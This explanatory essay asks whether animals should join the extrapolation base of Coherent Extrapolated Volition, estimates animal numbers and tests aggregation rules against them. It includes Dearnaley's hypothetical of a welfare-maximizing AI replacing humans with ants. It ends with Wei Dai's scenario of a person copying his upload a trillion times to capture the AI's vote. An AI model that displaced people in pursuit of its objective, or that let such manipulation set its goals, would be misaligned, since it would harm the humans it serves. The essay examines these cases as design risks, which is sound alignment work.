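# Animals in an extrapolation base: would the smallest and most numerous outvote humans?

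## What would it mean for an animal to join an extrapolation base?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do, if its builders can get it to do what they intend. The AI would act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had reflected for longer. The beings whose wishes the AI works out and combines make up its extrapolation base. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with humans in mind, and the base in the standard version is all living humans. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret (2023) proposed including all sentient beings, meaning those with experiences that feel good or bad to them. Animals vastly outnumber people, so anyone who includes them has to decide how much each one counts, and that decision may determine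 whether human wishes still affect what the AI does.

CEV is meant to spare the builders from having to write down the right values themselves, by having the AI look for those values in the people who will live with the result. Yudkowsky thought that if he listed ten inalienable rights for an AI to uphold, he would get at least three wrong, and everyone would then have to live with the mistakes.

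### From one person's wishes to everybody's

A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade, guessing that your friend would have asked for it if they had seen what was there. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment. Roughly, you take your model of your friend's mind, change only what your friend knows, and work out what they would then want. The result is your friend's extrapolated volition about drinks.

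Besides giving the simulated person more knowledge, Yudkowsky would have them consider more arguments and understand themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a civilization over time. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed, out of what they believe is public spirit, might change their mind after seeing how much of their motive was bitterness towards people who wear them. In the full proposal, the AI builds a detailed model of each person's mind and makes all these changes in that model, leaving the person's actual brain alone.

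Extrapolations can be unreliable in different ways, and the one that matters most with animals is what Yudkowsky calls "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present self. The lemonade example involves a very short distance. At a long distance, the present self would find the wish incomprehensible.

The "coherent" in the name concerns the step from one volition to many. The AI acts where extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they don't. It would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everybody would object, but it wouldn't choose a pizza topping for humanity, because nobody expects people's wishes to converge on one. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them. In the 2004 version, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference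 of 10%. Any procedure that turns many extrapolated volitions into one guide for action is an aggregation rule, and CEV's is a sketch. By the end of the same paper, Yudkowsky had demoted his rules about coherence to something that might or might not belong in the AI's starting instructions.

The standard proposal is much firmer about who goes in. It includes all existing humans, with equal weight, even infants and people in uncontacted tribes. The programmers get no extra say, since they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Animals are excluded, but Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated human majority decide "whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in a later round.

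### Choices that nobody can hand to the machine

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that even a very clever AI couldn't work out for itself who belongs in the base, because any procedure for deciding who counts has to start with somebody already counting. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, an AI told to ask everyone who "everyone" should include needs a list of whom to ask. In Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example, only humans get to decide whether the other species counts.

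Baum counted three such choices: standing (whose views go in), measurement (how the AI finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them). CEV includes a choice on all three, whether or not its supporters think of it in those terms. It gives standing to living humans, measures their views by extrapolating from a model of each mind, and aggregates them by coherence with equal weights.

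Adding an animal complicates every one of those answers. Measurement is already hard with people. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future. The rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and much of that range seems to come from differences in how the researchers asked. A cow can't fill in a questionnaire, though the AI could watch its behavior and scan its brain. But the AI's designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so Baum thinks they would have to build sweeping assumptions into whatever interprets the results.

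Equal weight stops looking like the neutral way to aggregate once the base includes animals. "One individual, one vote" needs little defence among eight billion humans, but it hardly makes sense for bacteria, which Baum mentions as an extreme case. A commenter on the Arbital article listed several alternatives, including equal weight for every living person, for every creature that the AI could plausibly extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived, and weight in proportion to present influence in the world. The commenter doubted that any of these was an obvious choice for people to settle on. That seems right, at least once the base extends past humans, so a designer who gives each ant one vote is making a contestable choice, as is one who gives it a millionth of a vote.

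### Being cared about, mattering, and voting

Much of the argument about animals and CEV runs together three things that a being might have. Take a hen.

If people care how the hen fares, her welfare enters standard CEV through their extrapolated volitions, but only as far as they care about it. The hen may also have a moral weight, which is how much her welfare counts compared with a human's. People who believe in moral weights will usually say that she has hers whether or not anybody cares about her. She may also have a vote, meaning that the AI extrapolates her own volition and gives it some voting weight in the aggregation rule.

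None of these implies the others. Most people would say that a six-year-old's pain matters as much as an adult's, yet no country lets six-year-olds vote. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. He suspects that leaving children out of the process would do limited harm if their parents were included, because parents care so much about their children's welfare. He is much less optimistic about future generations and farm animals, who have no such advocates. So a being with full moral weight but no vote can still do well if people who care about it have votes.

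Yudkowsky distinguishes between caring about animals' welfare and giving them votes in the Arbital article. Even if people ought to care about the welfare of mammals for its own sake, he writes, the extrapolated wishes of those mammals might be so strange that people would regret having included them. Someone can believe that a rat's suffering is as bad as similar suffering in a human and still not want a rat's idea of a good future to shape the actual one. So a scheme that bases voting weights directly on moral weights needs a separate argument for doing so. A moral weight measures how much is at stake for the animal, and it isn't obvious that the animal's influence over everyone else's future should increase with it.

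### Sentientist CEV

Moret's proposal, Sentientist CEV, gives animals themselves a vote. The AI aims to fulfill what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think about it in more ideal circumstances. Moret's main reason for the proposal is distrust of human goodwill as animals' only protection. At any given time, the AI acts only on the volitions of beings that exist then, and new beings join the base when they come into existence.

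Moret would include in the extrapolation base every entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because he argues that some chance of harming a being is worse than no chance. He doesn't put a number on "non-negligible", but he considers the evidence for sentience strong in vertebrates and many invertebrates, and thinks almost all animals qualify. That includes fish and, on any natural reading, insects. The rule leaves open how much an ant should count, and whether a being with a 5% chance of sentience should count for less than one with a 95% chance.

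Moret thinks that if an AI can model a human mind and work out how that mind would change with more knowledge and time, it can probably do the same for simpler minds, such as an ant's. He argues that every sentient being has goals, if only to have good experiences and be free of bad ones. He doesn't think an animal's inability to reflect on its goals rules out extrapolation, because humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions unaided either. In both cases, improvements to the modelled mind supply what the real one lacks.

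The part about modelling seems fair, since an ant's brain is a smaller thing to model than a human's. Improving the model is more difficult. In the lemonade case, you add one fact and leave the rest of your friend unchanged. Before a model of an ant could weigh an argument, somebody would have to give it concepts, something like language, and a memory able to hold the argument together. Nearly everything that determined what the model wanted would then have come from the person who added those parts. Different parts would presumably produce a different volition, and nothing in the original ant would determine which was correct.

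Yudkowsky encountered a version of this problem with human infants. He wrote that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind strictly on its own terms might produce a sort of super-infant that lacks the social complexity even to want what adults would call rescue. The idea that the baby is becoming an adult human comes from its genes and its parents, not from its present state of mind. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines humans who serve ants and have set up a council to determine what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The council has decided, amid controversy, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is even a fact here for the council to get right. The paper is about how humans could instruct a superintelligent AI, with the ants standing in for us, so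 his doubt also applies to human CEV. It applies less strongly there because an adult human already has wishes about her own wishes, and the extrapolation can start from those.

A defender of Sentientist CEV could settle for a simple kind of volition. The extrapolated volition of a fish may be little more than "make this stop hurting", which takes little extrapolation and is fairly easy to work out. That would achieve most of what Moret wants, because his case rests on the desire of victims not to suffer. He concedes that nobody has any idea what the full extrapolated preferences of a squirrel would look like. Simple volitions can still conflict with human ones when there are enough of them, since food and safety for every insect would take a lot of land, but they are unlikely to include a desire to control the world.

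### Where the numbers come in

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky explains why CEV shouldn't include all mammals and, in brackets, imagines animals ruling the world. "After human volitions are outvoted by the volitions of other animals", the animals' extrapolated volitions choose to turn them into God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. He gives no figures, and he is discussing mammals, which are among the less numerous animals. His worry also requires a majority that is both very large and very different from humans in what it wants. A small minority with strange wishes would seldom get its way, and a huge majority that wanted roughly what humans want would do humans no harm.

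Baum raised the problem of numbers separately, mostly about machines. If AIs have standing and are easy to copy, they "could easily drown out the human population". But he didn't treat this as a decisive reason to exclude them. He suggested that disenfranchising a group merely because it would win is what the white minority did to the black majority in South Africa under apartheid. The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who defends a human-only base solely because humans would be outnumbered. Its force depends on whether the excluded majority has political wishes, as black South Africans plainly did, and it is very unclear whether ants have any.

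In Moret's paper, too, large numbers are both a danger and a protection. He sees that an AI might create vast quantities of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, and that these could outweigh all humans and animals by many orders of magnitude. To prevent this, his rule about future beings gives those already in the base a say over who comes into existence next. Yet he argues that animals would be safe under his scheme because of the sheer number of volitions opposed to suffering, so he relies on the same weighing by number that he guards against with digital minds. The rule about newcomers also can't restrain the ants, because they would be in the base from the first day.

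A group is swamped when another group's numbers reduce its influence almost to nothing. Suppose ten people share an island with ten million ants, and the aggregation rule simply adds up votes. If all votes count equally, the people hold about one millionth of the total and are swamped. The obvious remedy is to shrink the ants' votes. But if each ant gets a billionth of a vote, all ten million together have a hundredth of one person's vote, which could only break an exact five-to-five tie among the people. The ants are then excluded in effect, meaning that they are formally in the base but their weight is so small that it never, or almost never, changes an outcome.

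A weight in between, a millionth of a vote per ant, would give the ants as a group exactly as many votes as the people. But that figure comes from counting the ants and dividing, not from what an ant is like or what anyone owes it. And if a billion mites joined the island on the same terms, they would bring a thousand votes against the people's ten. A scheme for the real world would have to cover fish, insects and worms together, with weights that someone could defend on grounds other than the result they produce. Sentientist CEV leaves open whether any such scheme can keep humans from being overwhelmingly outvoted without excluding animals in effect.

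## How far would humans be outnumbered if every animal had one vote?

If every animal had one vote, humans would hold about one vote in 54 billion. Soil roundworms would hold about 98% of the total, and mites and other small soil animals would hold most of the rest. All fish, birds and mammals, including humans, would together hold about two votes in a million.

Nobody can count all these animals, so researchers count small samples and scale up. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every major group of living things, and its appendix gives numbers of individuals to the nearest power of ten. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) combined 489 studies. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues,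 2023) covered arthropods, the animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, such as insects, mites and spiders. The figure for nematodes, or roundworms, comes from *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019). Figures for farm animals and wild mammals are harder to find in one place, so the table uses those Brian Tomasik collected in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*.

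In the table, 10¹⁵ means a one followed by fifteen zeros, which is a quadrillion.

| Group | Alive at one time | Uncertainty | Method and source | Per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.3 billion | A few percent | National censuses and registers | 1 |
| Farmed birds and mammals | 24 billion | About twofold for chickens | Country statistics for 2007, in Reducing Suffering | 3 |
| Wild birds | 10¹¹ | 40 to 400 billion | Scaling up from local counts; Bar-On and colleagues | 12 |
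| Wild mammals | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | Lowest estimate 25 billion | Scaling up from bird densities and a British count; Reducing Suffering | 12 to 120 |
| Wild fish | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more | Review of earlier studies; Bar-On and colleagues | 120,000 |
| Ants | 2×10¹⁶ | ±0.5×10¹⁶; other estimates 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | Leaf-litter samples plus corrections; Schultheiss and colleagues | 2.4 million |
| Soil arthropods, including ants | 10¹⁹ | 0.5 to 2×10¹⁹ | Average density in each type of habitat, times its area; Rosenberg and colleagues | 1.2 billion |
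| Marine arthropods | 10²⁰ | Copepods alone 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | Review of earlier studies; Bar-On and colleagues | 12 billion |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4×10²⁰ | ±0.64×10²⁰ | 6,759 soil samples and a statistical model; van den Hoogen and colleagues | 53 billion |

The livestock row leaves out farmed fish and shrimp, which number a few hundred billion. They far outnumber humans but are less than a thousandth as numerous as wild fish.

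### From soil samples to a world total

The nematode count matters most to the result, and it also illustrates how researchers arrive at such totals. Van den Hoogen and colleagues gathered 6,759 soil samples from every continent, some from published studies and some from unpublished collections. Researchers had extracted the nematodes from the top 15 centimetres of soil and counted them under a microscope. The median count was 2,329 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil in tundra, but only 81 in hot deserts.

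The team averaged any samples that fell within the same square kilometre, which left 1,876 squares outside Antarctica. For each square they looked up 73 properties on global maps, such as temperature, rainfall, soil acidity and soil carbon. They tried 405 statistical models that predict the number of nematodes from those properties. They tested each model by fitting it to nine tenths of the data and comparing its predictions with the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had held out every tenth once. Finally, they used the best model to predict the nematode density in each square kilometre of the world's soils, and added up the results.

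The predictions are rough for any one place. On data held back for testing, the best model accounted for about 43% of the variation between squares, and van den Hoogen and colleagues warn that even this figure may be too high. Errors in single squares partly cancel in the global total, which is therefore more reliable than the map. The Sahara and the Arabian Desert had few samples, but they probably have few nematodes too. Most of the known gaps make the total too low. Extraction can miss more than half the worms in a sample, and the count leaves out deeper soil, the sea floor, and the leaf litter of tropical forests, where nematodes are plentiful.

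The ant figure depends more heavily on corrections. Schultheiss and colleagues could scale up directly only from ants in leaf litter, which came to about 3×10¹⁵. The remaining 85% of their total consists of ants in trees and workers that stay in the nest, for which the data are much thinner. They left out underground ants. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, expect better data to raise the total. At one rainforest site in Borneo, fogging every layer of the canopy with insecticide brought down 806 ants per square metre, compared with 40 when fogging from the ground. But ecologists have probably sampled undisturbed habitats more often than disturbed ones, which would make the total too high.

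### Adding up the votes

Fish, soil arthropods and soil nematodes together number about 4.5×10²⁰, or 54 billion for each human. Birds, mammals and farm animals are too few to change the rounded total. Ants aren't added separately because the figure for soil arthropods already includes those that live on or in the ground. Counting them twice would hardly change this total, since they are less than 1% of soil arthropods, but it would matter in a scheme that gave ants more weight than mites.

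This sum leaves out marine invertebrates, whose numbers are much less certain. The main group is copepods, drifting crustaceans that are mostly a millimetre or two long. The highest estimate for them in Reducing Suffering, about 10²¹, is based only on the assumption that every litre of the ocean contains at least one. Adding 10²⁰ marine arthropods, the figure from Bar-On and colleagues, would reduce humans' share from one vote in 54 billion to one in 66 billion. Antarctic krill are well known but would add far fewer votes. The species contains about as much carbon as humanity, but an adult weighs about a gram, so there are perhaps 5×10¹⁴ of them, fewer than the fish.

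Some of these figures have already changed a lot. In 2018, Bar-On and colleagues put the number of land arthropods at 10¹⁸, relying on C. B. Williams's 1960 estimate from soil in southeast England. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated ten times as many. So it seems reasonable to ask what would happen if a figure were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

If there were only a hundredth as many nematodes, humans would hold one vote in 1.7 billion. Cutting the soil arthropods to a hundredth would barely change the total, because nearly all the animals are nematodes. If every animal figure were a hundred times too high, humans would still have only one vote in 540 million. Even a hundredth of the fish would outnumber humans by about 1,200 to 1, and that reduced fish figure is the bottom of the range in the table. Better counting is very unlikely to produce a human majority. That would take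 a rule that restricts who votes or gives some voters less weight.

Roger Dearnaley, who has written a series of essays on ethics for AI, considered how such a ratio would affect an AI that adds up welfare. He supposes that each ant has the same moral worth as a human, so that the range from a life barely worth living to the best possible life counts equally for both. Twenty quadrillion ants then outweigh humanity by a factor of a few million, and human wellbeing has almost no effect on the AI's decisions. On the figures above, improving every ant's life by one two-millionth of that range would count for more than raising every human from the bottom to the top.

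Dearnaley also thinks the AI would reduce the human population. The food, land and energy that keep one human comfortable could support many millions of ants, so an AI maximizing total welfare would replace humans with ants. If the rules forbade extinction, it might keep a breeding population of about a hundred people. It would then replace most of the ants with something even smaller.

If every animal's welfare counts equally and the AI adds it all up, humans become a rounding error. Replacing them with ants follows only if the AI should also count the welfare of ants it could create. Moret's rule about newcomers blocks that step, at least in theory. Dearnaley's argument also concerns welfare, while an extrapolation base combines wishes, and an ant with a vote might have no wish for more ants.

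### Who counts as one animal, and on which day?

A designer who gave every animal one vote would still have to decide when to count them. Populations rise and fall with the seasons, and only living beings have a vote under Moret's proposal, so the electorate would keep changing size, although summer in one hemisphere would partly offset winter in the other. Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers tend to sample arthropods when they are abundant. One estimate in Reducing Suffering puts the number of birds at about 87 billion, but it covers only breeding birds, and the total grows once their eggs hatch.

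A single-day count also doesn't account for how briefly some voters live. American farms slaughtered about 9.2 billion meat chickens in 2010, but only about 1.1 billion were alive at once, because a chicken killed at six weeks lives for only a ninth of a year. Around 600 such chickens could live one after another during a seventy-year human life. Counting every life, instead of everyone alive on a particular day, would give short-lived animals many more votes relative to humans.

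Eggs and larvae, which the ant estimate leaves out, could change the count even more. A female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, and in a stable population all but about two of her offspring die before they reproduce. Many fish lay thousands of eggs at a time. If one wild fish in a thousand had ten thousand living larvae, there would be ten larvae for every fish in the table.

Standard CEV gives human infants full weight, so a designer who left out fish larvae would need a reason that didn't also apply to babies. Lack of a nervous system would be a good reason to leave out a newly laid egg but not a larva that already swims and hunts, and somebody would have to choose a cutoff between the two. For most species, nobody knows when in development experience might begin, if it begins at all.

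With ants and bees, it isn't obvious what counts as an individual. Most workers never reproduce, and a colony can find food, defend itself and move to a new nest in ways that no single worker could manage. Some biologists therefore describe the colony as a kind of organism. According to the figures Rosenberg and colleagues use, beekeepers have about 100 million hives, with about 30,000 bees in each. Honeybees in hives would outvote humans by about 360 to 1 if each bee had a vote, but humans would outvote them by 83 to 1 if each hive had one.

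Counting each colony as one voter would help less with ants, because many colonies are small. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* reports that at one forest site, the only colonies with more than 1,000 workers were among fourteen nesting in small pieces of dead wood. If the world's ants lived in colonies of 1,000, there would still be 2,400 colonies for each human. The average colony would need about 2.4 million ants to bring that down to one. The overall result would hardly change even then, because nematodes, mites and springtails (tiny, soil-dwelling, wingless relatives of insects) don't form colonies of this kind.

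Parasites cause the opposite difficulty, because several voters can occupy one body. Bar-On and colleagues didn't separate parasites from their hosts when they estimated the mass of animals. That is a sensible shortcut for estimating mass, but if every animal had one vote, each worm in a sheep's gut would have as much say as the sheep.

The human share of the vote depends heavily on which animals are sentient. Humans would have one in every 54 billion votes if all animals were included, and one in 1.2 billion if nematodes were left out. Mites and springtails make up about 95% of soil arthropods, so excluding them too would raise the human share to about one in 60 million. If only vertebrates voted, humans would have roughly one vote in 120,000, and fish would have nearly all the others.

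Humans would be a minority even among mammals, the group Yudkowsky had in mind when he worried about being outvoted. Farms hold about 4.5 billion mammals. If there are 25 billion wild ones, humans would have about a fifth of the mammal vote, and if there are a trillion, less than 1%. Humans would be far less outnumbered than if worms could vote, but excluding the smallest animals still wouldn't give them a majority.

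The case for sentience in nematodes is much weaker than the case for fish. The best-studied species has only 302 neurons, and its reactions to harmful things may involve no experience. Suppose a designer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that nematodes feel anything. Under Moret's test, they would get 98% of the votes if that chance is not negligible and none if it is. Multiplying each nematode's vote by the chance that it is sentient would avoid this all-or-nothing choice, but nematodes would still have 53 million votes for every human vote.

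## When does being outnumbered mean being outvoted?

Being outnumbered doesn't harm people if nobody opposes what they want. Ants presumably have no view on which songs people write or which language a school teaches in, so humans would settle these matters among themselves even if every ant had a vote. But ants and humans both need land, and who gets it depends on the aggregation rule and on whether there is a limit to how much land an ant wants.

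Suppose an AI has to divide the world's ice-free land, roughly 130 million square kilometres, between 8.3 billion humans and 2×10¹⁶ ants. Each human and each ant has one vote, so humans hold about one vote in 2.4 million. Each voter wants as much land as possible for its own species. Real ants probably don't want this, but assuming total conflict makes it easiest to see how group size affects the outcome under each rule.

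### Adding and multiplying

The simplest rule adds up everybody's utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies someone's wishes, and picks the outcome with the highest total. But utility has no natural unit. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water makes the same choices whether you score the drinks 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 200 and 100, but the second set of scores would add far more to the total. A common remedy is to score each being's worst possible outcome 0 and its best 1.

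On this scale, giving humans another 1% of the land raises 8.3 billion human scores by 0.01 each, which adds 83 million points, but it also lowers 2×10¹⁶ ant scores by 0.01 each, which subtracts 200 trillion. The AI therefore keeps moving land to the ants until humans have none. This happens because the scale gives losing everything the same weight for an ant as for a human, whatever either of them feels.

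Giving each ant less weight can change who gets the land, but it doesn't lead to sharing. At about one 2.4-millionth of a human vote per ant, all the ants together have as much voting weight as all the humans. The ants take all the land if their weight is slightly higher than that, and the humans take it all if it is slightly lower.

Weighted Nash bargaining, which builds on the work of the mathematician John Nash, spreads benefits more widely because it multiplies utilities instead of adding them. The AI raises each being's utility to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and picks the outcome with the largest product. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so the AI avoids outcomes that leave any being with nothing. The choice of units also doesn't affect the result, because doubling one being's utilities multiplies the product for every outcome by the same factor.

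Let h be the humans' share of the land, H their total weight and A the ants' total weight. If utility is proportional to land, the AI maximizes

hᴴ × (1 − h)ᴬ

This is largest when its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm is

H ln h + A ln(1 − h)

At the maximum, moving a sliver of land from one side to the other makes no difference, so H/h = A/(1 − h). Solving for h gives

h = H/(H + A)

Each side's share of the land equals its share of the weight. An AI that added up weighted utilities would split the land the same way if utility were logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a side's land is worth the same to that side.

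With one vote each, humans would get about 54 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Manhattan. Each person would get 65 square centimetres, slightly more than a playing card, and so would each ant. Unlike the adding rule, this one changes the shares smoothly as the weights change, so a designer could produce any split by choosing the weights, but would still need a reason for choosing them.

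Nash bargaining also needs a baseline, which is what each party has if there is no deal. The calculation above set the baseline at no land. If it were what everyone has now, humans would keep their present land, and the votes would affect only the division of whatever the AI added. That would protect humans very well. But a caged hen's baseline would be her cage, and she could leave it only under a deal that made no farmer worse off.

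### Lotteries and parliaments

The AI could instead pick one being at random and do what that being wants. Humans would have one chance in 2.4 million of getting all the land, and would otherwise get none. If the AI held a separate draw for each square kilometre, humans could expect to win about 54 of them, the same as under Nash bargaining. But the strength of a preference doesn't affect the odds in either lottery, so an ant with a faint preference has the same chance of being drawn as a human whose life is at stake.

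A parliament can take strength of feeling into account. Arbital suggests settling disagreements in CEV with a version of the parliamentary model Nick Bostrom devised for choosing between ethical theories. Each extrapolated volition has a delegate, and delegates trade votes, so a delegate who cares strongly about one issue can concede others to win it. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a small number of people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, since few others would gain much from the cruelty.

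Humans in a parliament of ants would have less success. The ants' delegates would let humans decide about schools and music, but they wouldn't need human votes on land, because a solid majority can pass whatever it likes without trading.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favours proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) explains that delegates in the CEV version bargain as if such a lottery were coming, although it never takes place. Cederborg points out that without this assumption, any solid majority could do anything it wanted to everyone else. Because the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, human delegates can threaten to vote for giving humans all the land. That option would have a one in 2.4 million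 chance of winning, so the ants would give up at most that fraction of the land to remove the risk, and humans would again get 54 square kilometres.

Cederborg argues mainly that the imagined lottery gives malicious people far too much power. He describes a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. The other delegates have to treat this as a real risk, so they agree to a lesser punishment, which could still be horrifying. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. If 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the other 99% would hand over the entire future to avoid a 1% chance of hell.

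Humans could use the same leverage against ants only if they sincerely wanted an outcome about 2.4 million times as bad for ants as the best outcome is good. An outnumbered group that wishes nobody harm gets almost nothing, so even apart from how it benefits fanatics, this kind of parliament is a poor safeguard for humans.

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for her wellbeing or she would approve of the AI counting it. This would protect humans from an animal majority that wanted to hurt them. But an ant that wants the land under somebody's house has no preference about that person, so the rule would not affect competition for land.

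### Acting only where volitions agree

CEV's own rule is more cautious, because the AI acts only where extrapolated volitions cohere, and if they are too chaotic, it suspends itself or calls a programmer. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to take less agreement than steering the world towards a particular future. So if the ants want the humans' land and the humans strongly object, the AI may leave the land alone. The ants can object in the same way if humans want to plough a meadow full of nests, which leaves humans deadlocked rather than outvoted.

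Whether humans are outvoted depends on how small a group can block an action. If objections count in proportion to the number of objectors, the ants' support far outweighs humanity's objection, and the ants take the land. To protect humans from ants, the rule would have to let a group as small as one in every 2.4 million voters block an action. Under the same rule, about 3,500 people could block anything in a base that contained only humans.

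If the base included all the animals in the reference populations, humanity could block an action only if objections from one voter in 54 billion were enough. A quarter of a hectare of average soil contains about 8.3 billion roundworms, roughly as many as there are people, so those roundworms could block anything that humanity could. The AI could still prevent disasters that nearly every creature would object to, but it would get little else done. A campaign to wipe out disease-carrying mosquitoes would probably be blocked because the mosquitoes would object.

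Deadlock also favours whoever is already doing well. When the AI doesn't act, humans still own the farms and the hens stay in their cages.

Yudkowsky worried about too much inertia even with only humans in the base. When he demoted his coherence rules, he suggested that "a sufficiently strong win" might have to be able to rewrite the AI's starting instructions entirely. That may be sensible for humans, who seldom agree by large margins. But ants would hold 99.99996% of the votes, and if they agreed on anything, they would win by almost the largest margin possible. Easing the deadlock this way would therefore let ants outvote humans.

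A designer could also give one group a veto. Arbital describes such a check in case 90% of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI works out everyone's volition, and the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors then approve or reject the result as a whole. Yudkowsky considers trying an animal version first, subject to the same check. He answers that animals aren't sponsoring the project and can't get angry at being left out. A human veto would protect humans from being wiped out, but animals would get only what humans allowed.

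### What would it cost to satisfy every ant?

An actual ant may want nothing more once it has food, safety and a sound nest. Dearnaley estimates that an ant needs about a ten-millionth of the resources a human does. At that rate, 2×10¹⁶ ants need as much as 2 billion humans, about a quarter of humanity. In his illustration, a rich future society spends a million dollars a year on each human and ten cents on each ant.

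If the AI had enough resources for 10.3 billion comfortable human lives, it could satisfy every human and every ant, and the votes wouldn't matter. If it had only enough for 8.3 billion, an AI that adds up scaled utilities would provide for the ants first, because each ant needs so little, and humans would share the remaining 76%. Nash bargaining with equal votes gives the same result, since each ant stops taking once it has enough. Losing a quarter of the resources would hurt humans, but far less than being left with a playing card's worth of land.

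Ants, however, would take relatively few resources to satisfy. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all animals together contain about thirty times as much carbon as humans do. If needs rose in proportion to body mass, satisfying every animal would take about thirty times the resources needed to satisfy humanity. The true figure may be lower, because most of those animals are cold-blooded and use less energy for their size. But if the AI didn't have enough resources to satisfy every animal, adding up scaled utilities would give humans one of the lowest priorities, behind almost all smaller animals.

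Some conflicts would remain however many resources the AI had. For example, a wolf's desire to eat conflicts with a deer's desire not to be eaten. Dearnaley thinks the AI would have to feed predators substitutes and still stop many of them from hunting. Well-fed animals also breed, so the AI would have to provide more and more until food ran short again, unless it controlled births in every species.

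Giving ants votes is therefore not enough to make Dearnaley's argument that ants would displace humans work. It works if ants' wants have no limit, as in the division of land above, or if the AI can create more ants and count their satisfaction. In the second case, the resources that take one human from the worst possible life to the best could do the same for ten million ants, so the AI gains almost ten million points each time it replaces a human. Humanity's whole budget would support another 8.3×10¹⁶ ants, about four times as many as there are now.

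The scaling, which caps each score at 1, was meant to guard against "utility monsters", beings with such enormous scores that they would be entitled to everything. But it also lets an ant reach the maximum with so few resources that ants become utility monsters per unit of resources. Dearnaley would remove the incentive to favor ants by weighting animals roughly in proportion to the resources they need, though he admits that he has no independent moral reason for doing so.

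### Would extrapolated ants want what ants want now?

Moret replied to Dearnaley that the AI would act on what ants would want after extrapolation, which may be very different from what they want now. Extrapolated ants might want actual ants to become superhumanly intelligent, just as extrapolated humans might want that for humans. The AI would also look for the outcome that best fits everyone's volitions together. Moret thinks it would let humans die out only if it couldn't find a more coherent outcome that respected more human volitions. He considers this unlikely but not impossible, and he says the exchange made him less inclined to favour putting Sentientist CEV into practice.

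Nobody can infer an extrapolated ant's wishes from a present ant's behavior, so Moret is right that the takeover isn't certain. But the wish he gives as an example would make things much worse for humans. An ant needs a ten-millionth of what a human needs only as long as it remains an ant. If every ant became a being with human needs, the ants would need 2.4 million times the resources humanity uses. Minds running on computers might need less, but their needs would have to fall by a factor of 2.4 million just to bring the ants' total down to what humanity uses.

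Extrapolation might instead make ants kinder. Moret expects the improved models to reason better and be more cooperative. In humans, extrapolation could build on the concern most people already have for some strangers, but a worker ant mostly serves her colony. If extrapolation strengthened that tendency, she might want more and bigger colonies. If the designers added a general concern for other species, the ants' kindness to humans would come from the designers.

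Searching for an outcome that suits everyone is a better defence, if such an outcome exists. It does if ants want modest amounts and their numbers stay the same. A superintelligent AI might also find far more resources in space, although Dearnaley notes that matter, energy and room would still be limited. Expansion would postpone the conflict while resources grew faster than wants and populations.

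Moret argues that there are strong reasons to prefer Sentientist CEV to the human-only version, but doesn't conclude that anybody should build it, because other reasons might outweigh them. For example, the AI might create vast numbers of digital minds and misjudge their suffering, or the attempt to build it might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

### Do 20 quadrillion similar wishes count separately?

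Ants can outvote humans only if they tend to vote the same way. Suppose each ant chose between two options by tossing a coin. With 2×10¹⁶ tosses, the gap between heads and tails would typically be around 140 million, so 8.3 billion humans voting together would win practically every time. But the ants need only a very slight tendency to agree, since a split of 50.00003% to 49.99997% would defeat a united humanity. If their volitions are nearly identical, almost all of them will vote the same way.

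Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* raises the same problem with copies of a human. A villain, Dr. Evil, is losing the race to build a powerful AI, and his rivals are about to switch on one that gives all humans equal weight. He uploads his mind to a computer and makes a trillion copies, leaving everyone else with less than 1% of the weight. He gives each copy a unique experience, in case the AI would count exact duplicates as one person. The copies are still nearly identical, so they compress well enough to fit in storage that would otherwise hold only a few hundred minds.

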